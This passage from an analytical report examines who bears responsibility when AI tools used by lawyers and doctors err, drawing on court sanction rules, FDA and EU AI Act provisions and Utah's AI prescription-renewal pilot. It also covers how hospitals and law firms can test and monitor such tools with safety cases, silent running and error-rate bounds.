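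Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a law firm normally shares responsibility for violations by its lawyers and employees, and the penalty in *Mata* covered the firm as well. A court can't fine a client for a lawyer's bad legal argument, although the client may still lose the case. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, but not when the judge raises the problem. The rule allows sanctions only against lawyers, firms and parties, so a judge can't use it against the company that made the AI tool.

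The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Lawyers should understand what a tool can and can't do, supervise colleagues who use it, and get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually work.

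The opinion allows the depth of checking to vary by task. A lawyer who has tested a summarising tool on some contracts and found it accurate may not need to reread the rest. This is practical, but a small test is weak evidence of accuracy, because the true error rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 summaries without an error.

Some state courts have written more specific rules. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), a pair of orders dated May 28, requires everyone who signs a filing to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on June 15 and covers people without lawyers. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The justices also barred lower courts from requiring people to disclose AI use in their filings, because local courts had adopted differing requirements.

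Florida's wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Signers vouch for a document's general grounds only to the best of their knowledge, but the statement about legal authorities has no such qualification. On its face, a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed an invented case has made a false representation, though the judge may choose not to punish it. The rule applies no matter who or what wrote the citation, so a judge doesn't have to determine whether AI was used, which the lawyers in *Whiting* refused to say. But the new statement covers only legal authorities, not facts such as witness testimony.

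Connecticut's judges require filers to verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. This requirement would cover a fictitious witness only if AI generated the witness.

The Florida Bar may rule out AI agents for some legal work. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion on these agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Under the proposal, they should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A ban makes sense for these tasks because a lawyer who reviews a deposition afterwards can't take back a question the agent has already asked a witness.

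Ethics opinions and bar discipline don't reach most of the people who file false citations. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, and about 60% involved people representing themselves.

### The doctor's duty to give reasons

State medical boards license and discipline US doctors. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The policy isn't binding, but JD Supra points out that the federation represents 71 boards with power over doctors. The World Medical Association also holds that the physician keeps ultimate responsibility for care.

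A doctor who follows AI advice should be ready to explain why. According to the FSMB, following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should write down the reason and be prepared to defend it if the patient comes to harm. Even when a model is too complex for anyone to trace how it reached an answer, the doctor must offer a reasonable interpretation of the answer and explain why following or ignoring it was right.

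The FSMB wants the medical record to show how the doctor used the AI's output, whether or not the doctor agreed with it, but it specifically asks for a written reason only when the doctor disagrees. Agreeing is therefore less work, which in a busy clinic could encourage the over-reliance that the policy warns about. Asking for a short written reason in both cases would remove the imbalance.

Patients can also sue. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided, and that this caused an injury. The same test applies when a doctor uses AI advice. If a doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to the patient on warfarin without arranging any monitoring, the software's recommendation is a poor defence, because a competent doctor should know about the interaction.

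Ignoring sound AI advice can create liability too. Suppose the software recommends an extra blood test, the doctor skips it and the patient bleeds. If a competent doctor would have ordered the test without AI, skipping it was negligent, and the stored recommendation makes this easier to prove. If the advice went beyond normal practice, the doctor has a stronger defence, since courts usually judge doctors by what the profession does. That defence will weaken as AI use becomes normal practice. A jury that knows how the case ended may also judge the doctor too harshly for ignoring the advice, because it doesn't see the bad recommendations the doctor rightly rejected.

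### The US exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and the maker of a device may need its permission before selling it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device in 2016. The software must pass four tests, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail:

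- Inputs: it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and studies.
- Recommendations: it supports or advises a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Independent review: it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

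Software that advises patients fails the recommendations test, so the exemption depends on the software's intended user as well as its function.

The independent review test matters most for generative AI. The FDA recommends that developers trying to meet it explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, which data they used and how well it performed. The agency also recommends that the software show how its advice fits the patient and identify any missing information. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the test because the doctor can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

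Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test no matter how good its explanations are, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA bases this limit partly on automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, which had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that software previously had to offer a list of recommendations to be exempt from the device rules. The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests for exemption. The FDA issued a version with a minor correction on January 29.

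This is a promise of leniency, which the FDA could withdraw without a vote in Congress. A single recommendation also changes the doctor's task, because the doctor only has to agree with it rather than compare options from a list. The FDA's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, none of which would reveal that the patient takes warfarin.

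### A sepsis alert and a literature assistant

Two hypothetical products show how the tests work. A hospital's sepsis alert reads a patient's record and sounds an alarm when it detects probable sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A literature assistant takes a doctor's description of a patient, searches guidelines and journals, and writes an answer with citations.

| Test | Sepsis alert | Literature assistant |
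|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Passes with occasional vital signs; fails if it analyses hourly heart rates | Passes with typed text; fails if it analyses a photograph of a rash |
| Information | Passes if it uses only ordinary facts from the record | Passes if it uses guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and similarly reliable sources |
| Recommendations | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis | Passes with a list of options; a single one depends on the FDA's leniency |
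| Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what it shows the doctor |

The sepsis alert is therefore a device, and the FDA lists a nearly identical product among its examples. Better explanations or citations would not change that classification.

The literature assistant could qualify, but citations alone may not be enough. If it relies on a study that the doctor can't open, it has the same problem as the depression software. It should also indicate when it lacks a fact it needs, such as the patient's kidney function. Showing how an LLM reached its recommendation is harder because, as Ashoo points out, the model generates its explanation too.

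The test also depends on what the developer intends. An emergency doctor can ask an urgent question of an assistant intended for unhurried research, and will have as little time to check its answer as to check an alarm.

A bigger weakness is that the law requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that they do so successfully. The citations that help a product qualify for the exemption may also make its errors more convincing, as the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests.

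### Medical devices and courts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, even if the companies are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in this group. A simple literature search tool may fall outside it, but software that gives advice about a particular patient is probably included. Unlike in the US, showing the doctor the basis for a recommendation doesn't exempt the software.

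AI is high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration are also high-risk, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would probably count. Software that only turns handwritten filings into readable text would not be high-risk. The category covers work for judges, so a law firm's research tool is generally outside it even when it makes the same mistakes.

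Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

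This puts part of the responsibility on the developer and the hospital or court, which is better than relying only on the professional. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. The first Lahore trial also suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and blames the delay partly on late technical standards. The amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

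| System | Date |
|---|---|
| AI that assists courts | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already on the market | August 2, 2030 |

AI systems for courts that are on the market before December 2027 come under the rules early only if someone substantially modifies them. A court could therefore use an older research tool for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

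The amendments also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

Manufacturers wanted a larger change. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that medical device law already sets rigorous requirements and that a second set of rules adds paperwork without making products safer. Industrial machinery got an exemption, but medical devices stayed under the high-risk rules. The European Commission can still lift particular duties where device law gives equivalent protection, and the trade group now hopes to get the rest of what it wants when device law is revised. Removing duplicate paperwork would do patients little harm, as long as the duty to design for human oversight remains in one of the two laws.

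### Whether professional review is enough

Professional review is central to both American and European rules. The trials with wrong AI advice give little reason to think this review is enough, because doctors missed many errors even when they had time to look for them.

Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three steps. The doctor confirms that the cited sources contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. Finding a source is quick, but the rest can amount to redoing the work. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, in which the rate of evidence support was only 60% to 65%. He thinks the FSMB's position made sense in 2024 but doubts that doctors can still verify what AI tells them.

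There is still a good case for holding the professional responsible. A doctor can examine the patient, ask about allergies and reject the software's advice, but the developer never meets the patient. Professionals who could blame the software would have less reason to check its output, and many of the sanctioned lawyers could have avoided sanctions with a simple search. An injured patient also needs someone to sue. The doctor is easy to identify and usually insured, while a claim over the software may involve the company that trained the model, the one that built the product and the hospital that set it up.

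These arguments are much weaker for errors that a reasonable check would not reveal. A doctor reading a chart summary can't tell that the software never processed the note about a penicillin allergy, and a clinician in Nairobi can't respond to a red alert that fails to appear. Holding them liable might compensate a patient, but it would do little to prevent the same error from happening again, because only the developer can fix the software.

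A fix by the developer also protects every user at once, which individual lawyers cannot do by being careful. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the text of the invented *Varghese* decision to their databases because Castel had attached it to his ruling in *Mata*. Within days they removed the text and added disclaimers. They now put warnings on rulings that discuss suspected hallucinations.

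A simple calculation shows why it matters who has to act:

errors that get through = e × (1 − c)

Here e is the share of AI answers that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that the professional catches. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong. A reviewer who catches 16% of the errors, about the rate for the junior clinicians checking GPT-4o, lets through wrong answers in 4.2% of cases. Either training the reviewer to catch two-thirds of the errors or reducing the tool's error rate to 2% would alone cut this to 1.7%. No trial has yet shown how to quadruple a doctor's detection rate, so improving the tool looks more promising. The gain from improving it would be smaller if the remaining errors were also harder to spot.

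Hospitals and law firms also bear some responsibility, because they choose the tools and decide how many patients or filings each person handles. A clinical officer who sees six patients an hour has ten minutes for each, including any time spent checking the AI. Rule 11 already makes law firms share responsibility for their lawyers' filings, and it seems fair to expect the same of a hospital that buys a tool and leaves staff no time to check it.

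A sensible division would hold professionals responsible for errors that a reasonable check would have caught, and developers responsible for the rest. The two sides in a lawsuit would often disagree about which kind of error had occurred. Studies of how often competent users catch particular errors would help courts decide, and would also give developers a reason to measure this before selling a product.

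### Suing the developer

US law on developers' liability is unsettled. The maker of a defective product may have to compensate anyone the product injures, but courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide could proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The ruling came early in the case, and the judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

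The same month, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT's output could be wrong, and the journalist had soon found out that the story was false. Neither case involved a doctor's or lawyer's decision, but *Walters* suggests that a developer could use its warnings as a defence when a professional fails to check the output. Drug makers have a similar defence, since they can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor.

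Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would treat AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools for clients, if the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act's disclosure requirement is useful, but protection from lawsuits would be hard to justify for errors that a professional could not have caught even after reading the disclosures.

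The EU has moved towards holding developers liable by treating software, including AI, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence, and a court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a defective prescribing tool could therefore sue its maker, but a client who lost a contract dispute because their lawyer cited a case invented by AI would still have to seek compensation from the lawyer.

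## Testing and monitoring AI that professionals rely on

Lawmakers in the US and Europe count on doctors, lawyers and judges to catch an AI tool's mistakes, but have set no minimum for how many they must catch. A hospital or law firm therefore has to work out for itself whether a tool and the people checking it are good enough together. Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a system for a stated use, before and after it is introduced.

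### From a written purpose to a repeat test

A hospital should begin by writing down what the tool is for, who will use it and which failures would do the most damage. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "suggests an antibiotic for an adult with a urinary infection, for a doctor to approve" rather than "answers clinical questions". An obvious worst failure for that tool would be recommending trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin. The hospital should also set the pass mark before testing, because staff will be tempted to lower it once they see the results.

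The next step is to test the model on the hospital's own past cases. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using consecutive cases, which include the unclear ones that a hand-picked set tends to leave out. It also warns against giving the model information from later in the patient's care, since sepsis, for example, is easy to detect if the record shows that someone has already started antibiotics.

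A tool can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. In McKinney and colleagues' example, 5% of notes document a condition, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it. Testers should count errors of omission and commission separately, and list what a good answer must contain before they read the tool's answer. They should also run each case several times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

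The hospital can then run the tool silently, so that it processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. Reviewers later compare that output with what the clinicians decided. Silent running exposes problems that don't appear in tidy test cases, such as slow responses, empty fields in the record and local abbreviations. McKinney and colleagues describe it as a middle tier of evidence, above tests on old cases and below randomised comparison with routine care. Silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the tool's advice. The hospital also needs to decide in advance what reviewers should do if the tool spots a real danger to a patient.

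Release should start with a few users and a written rule for when to halt it. Problems with alerts often appear only at this stage, as they did in Penda's clinics. Once everyone has the tool, the hospital keeps checking a sample of its output and collecting reports of errors.

When the supplier changes the model, earlier test results do not automatically apply to the new version. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version, one that does not update itself, and comparing models on the same cases. If an old and a new version each get 285 of 300 cases right, the new one may still fail on ten that the old one handled correctly, possibly including the case of the patient on warfarin. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes.

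In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance for hospitals on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so a hospital could follow all of it and still use a tool that is wrong too often.

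### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The supplier has to explain why its test results justify using the product, which an ordinary test report does not require.

England's National Health Service requires safety cases for health software under two standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Both organisations must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add controls such as a warning or a second check, then rate it again and justify any remaining risk.

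The table shows part of a safety case for an imaginary antibiotic assistant. The top claim is that the assistant will not lead doctors to prescribe an antibiotic that is dangerous in combination with warfarin.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant avoids the combination when it knows about the warfarin | No failures in 100 test cases | The failure rate could still be about 3% |
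| It knows which patients take warfarin | A comparison of clinic records with pharmacy records | Some patients get warfarin elsewhere |
| Doctors notice when it fails | A test with planted errors | Doctors may check less carefully on a busy day |

The manufacturer can test the first step, which is the only one about the model. The other two steps depend on the clinic's records and staff, which is a good reason to have a separate standard for the user.

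The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the system approved. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A hospital could guard against this by having someone who had no part in choosing the tool argue that it is unsafe. Law firms have no equivalent standard, but a partner could write a two-page safety case for a research tool.

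### Errors that get past review

The share of a tool's answers that are wrong and acted on is its error rate times the share of its errors that reviewers miss. For example, if a clinic gets 20,000 answers a year from a tool, 4% are wrong and its doctors miss a quarter of those, the doctors act on 200 wrong answers a year, or 1% of all answers.

A tool with a third of the errors would cause a third of the harm only if m stayed the same. It probably won't, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose the 4% consists of 3% obvious errors, of which doctors miss a tenth, and 1% plausible ones, of which they miss 70%. A new version removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones. All the figures in the table are invented.

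| | Answers that are wrong | Errors missed | Wrong answers acted on, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4.0% | 25% | 200 |
| New version, equally careful doctors | 1.3% | 56% | 146 |
| New version, less careful doctors | 1.3% | 72% | 188 |

The error rate falls by two-thirds, but the number of wrong answers doctors act on falls by only about a quarter. In the last row, doctors trust the better tool more and miss 30% of obvious errors and 85% of plausible ones, which cancels most of that smaller reduction.

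Missing information can also link the two factors. If a patient's record omits a drug, the AI and the doctor who reads the same record will probably make the same mistake. Reviewers who are good at catching the tool's other errors may catch almost none of these. A clinic should therefore estimate m from the tool's own mistakes, and again after each major update.

### What a clean record can show

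A tool that has made no serious errors in testing may simply not have had enough chances. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To support a claim that serious failures occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no serious failures. If one serious failure occurs, the number needed rises to about 4,750.

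| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule holds only if the test cases resemble those the tool will handle later, the tool doesn't change and the tester notices every failure. If the tester recognises only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of only one in 500. Testing on 3,000 easy cases also provides little evidence of how the tool will handle hard ones.

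### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, under a pilot with the company Doctronic. The state runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI products. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

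A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

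#### The 250 reviews

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians had to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sets a much lower number, requiring physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, gives the same numbers as the agreement in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

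The difference matters because the original list had about 190 drugs in nine classes. If each class had 250 cases without a serious failure, the upper bound on the serious failure rate would be 1.2% for every class, but with 250 patients in total, that bound applies only to the whole mixture, which could be mostly people taking blood pressure pills. Five of the listed drugs prevent blood clots. If patients were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the 250 would be taking one of those five, and even seven patients without a serious failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 35%.

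Adding the next 1,000 patients would lower the overall bound to 0.24%, or about one in 400. That is reasonable evidence for an allergy tablet but weak evidence for a blood thinner. The monthly samples would add little evidence about rare errors. If the system handled 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, physicians reviewing 5% to 10% of them would see a dangerous one every five to ten months on average.

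The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion, a company that renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs in a similar pilot. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The system could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, even though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%.

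#### The first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. So out of 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals for which the reviewing physician wanted more information, and made about nine referrals that physicians considered overly cautious.

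A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had held back. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two agreed with the AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This figure is generous because counting either physician's approval can only raise the rate. Both figures would fail Legion's test.

A disputed renewal wasn't necessarily dangerous. The state reported that the disputed cases it had seen early on carried minor to moderate risk at most. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* add that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, so some of the 9% probably reflects ordinary differences of opinion.

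The 91% figure may also be too high. The physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing the AI's recommendations, so they may have deferred to them. Silent running would avoid this problem by having physicians decide some cases from the patient's answers alone. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could compare such decisions with the AI's.

A more basic problem is that physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer and doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the case counts as agreement. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, warns of this in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). He says patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

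Utah's AI office accepts in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that pharmacy records are much less informative than a full medical record, which would show kidney function, recent hospital stays and drugs a doctor has stopped. It still recommends encouraging patients to share their full medical records rather than requiring them to. Its reasons are that about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular doctor, that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew drugs without full records, and that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory checks.

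The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because the original list includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum gives both as examples of drugs for which blood results matter. For blood thinners, the office proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a physician visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

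Doctronic had little direct evidence before the launch. Its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, with no "clinical hallucinations". By the rule of three, the true hallucination rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Diagnosis is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

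#### The programme's present state

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, partly because nobody had consulted the board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and let the pilot continue. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group, and the state has removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

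About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to approve each renewal the AI recommended. Either it had handled fewer than 250 patients or the state had prolonged the review. Utah therefore had no evidence yet about how the system would perform without that supervision. The agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year, so the pilot needs that extension to continue past late October 2026.

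Review in the second phase may be weaker than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases, while the agreement has physicians review every case for 1,000 patients. The company also says it can tune the system, which was found to be too cautious, to approve more requests. This change would affect the borderline cases that physicians used to see, so the state should treat the tuned system as a new version and repeat the first phase.

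Meanwhile, Utah is expanding its use of AI in medicine. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription renewals, and pelvic floor therapy care plans. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that these could eventually run without human review. A first prescription is harder to assure than a renewal because no doctor has already decided that the drug suits the patient.

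### Five safeguards compared

Hospitals and law firms can add safeguards to ordinary review, besides having a second model check the output. The table compares five of them.

| Safeguard | Catches best | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic citation check | Invented cases and false quotations | Strong for whether a source exists | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Link to the source passage | Invented facts and wrong attributions | Mixed | Omissions |
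| Professional's own answer recorded first | Correct views dropped because of the AI | Some, from experiments | Mistakes that the professional shares |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers who aren't really checking | Good as a measurement, little as a remedy | Real errors may look different |
| Incident reports | Failures that got past everything else | Good for single failures, poor for rates | Errors that nobody notices |

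Citation checks give the most benefit for the effort, since software can do them in seconds. Links to sources make checking quicker, but they can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the dermatology study of CORA suggests.

The physicians in that study recorded their own answers first and still dropped some correct ones when the AI was wrong, so this practice may reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and other Harvard researchers found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants liked those designs least. Recording answers first also gives a hospital a list of cases in which the AI changed someone's mind, which are the most useful cases to audit.

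Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes added to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. Seeding errors is the most direct way to estimate m. Hospitals should use practice cases or remove seeded errors automatically before anyone can act on them. Reviewers who expect seeded errors may be unusually careful, so the estimated detection rate is probably slightly too high.

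Incident reports take little effort to collect and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are poor evidence that a tool is safe. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is mildly reassuring, but patients who bleed weeks after a prescription renewal may not connect the bleeding with the chatbot, and physicians were still approving every prescription.

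### A plan for a clinic

Suppose a clinic with 12 doctors wants a tool that answers treatment questions about adult outpatients. The clinic excludes emergencies and pregnancy from the tool's use, and identifies the two worst failures as a dangerous drug combination and a missed reason to send the patient to hospital. The hours below are rough assumptions.

| Step | Work | Hours in the first year |
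|---|---|---|
| Local test | Two doctors spend 15 minutes each on 150 consecutive past questions | 75 |
| Silent running | One doctor compares 200 live answers with colleagues' decisions, 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Seeded errors | All 12 doctors review 10 practice cases, 5 minutes each | 10 |
| Monitoring | One doctor checks 20 answers a month, 10 minutes each | 40 |
| Repeat tests | The clinic reruns the local test after two updates | 40 |

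After silent running, three doctors use the tool for a month before the rest get it. They write down a provisional plan before opening the tool's answer, at least for high-risk drugs. If any recommendation could have caused serious harm, the clinic halts the release until it understands the cause.

The total is 198 hours, or about $30,000 at $150 an hour, plus the licence. A small clinic might reasonably share the local test with others that use similar records and see similar patients.

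If all 350 test and silent cases are free of serious failures, the true rate of such failures could still be about 0.9%. A clinic with 12 doctors also has no realistic chance of finding out whether the AI makes its patients healthier, since the Kenyan trial could not settle that question with more than 9,000 patients.

### A plan for a law firm

Suppose a firm with 20 lawyers wants a research tool for finding and summarising cases. The worst failures would be presenting an overruled case as good law, misstating a holding and missing a decision that binds the court. The firm bans its lawyers from using the tool to summarise trial testimony, because they couldn't detect an invented witness by checking a case database.

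The test starts with 60 questions from closed matters, including some that contain a false assumption or involve an overruled case. Lawyers list the authorities that a good answer needs, then spend 45 minutes grading each answer, or 45 hours in total. Next, for each of 30 live questions, a lawyer finishes the research without AI and a colleague spends half an hour comparing it with the tool's answer. These comparisons take 15 hours in total.

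One practice group then uses the tool for two months. Software checks that every citation in a filing exists and that quotations match, and the lawyer who signs the filing reads each case. Once a month, someone else rechecks every authority in two finished memos. With 12 authorities per memo and five minutes per authority, this takes 24 hours a year. Repeating the original test after two updates takes only another 30 hours because the lists of authorities already exist.

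The total is 114 hours, or about $34,000 at an assumed $300 an hour, plus the cost of the tool and the citation checker. This excludes the time lawyers spend reading the cases, which they should be doing anyway.

Even if the tool answered ninety questions without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3.3%, which is far too high for anyone to stop reading the cases. The plan also doesn't test whether the tool saves time once that reading is counted. The firm could find out by assigning some research questions to the tool at random and recording the total hours, including the checks.
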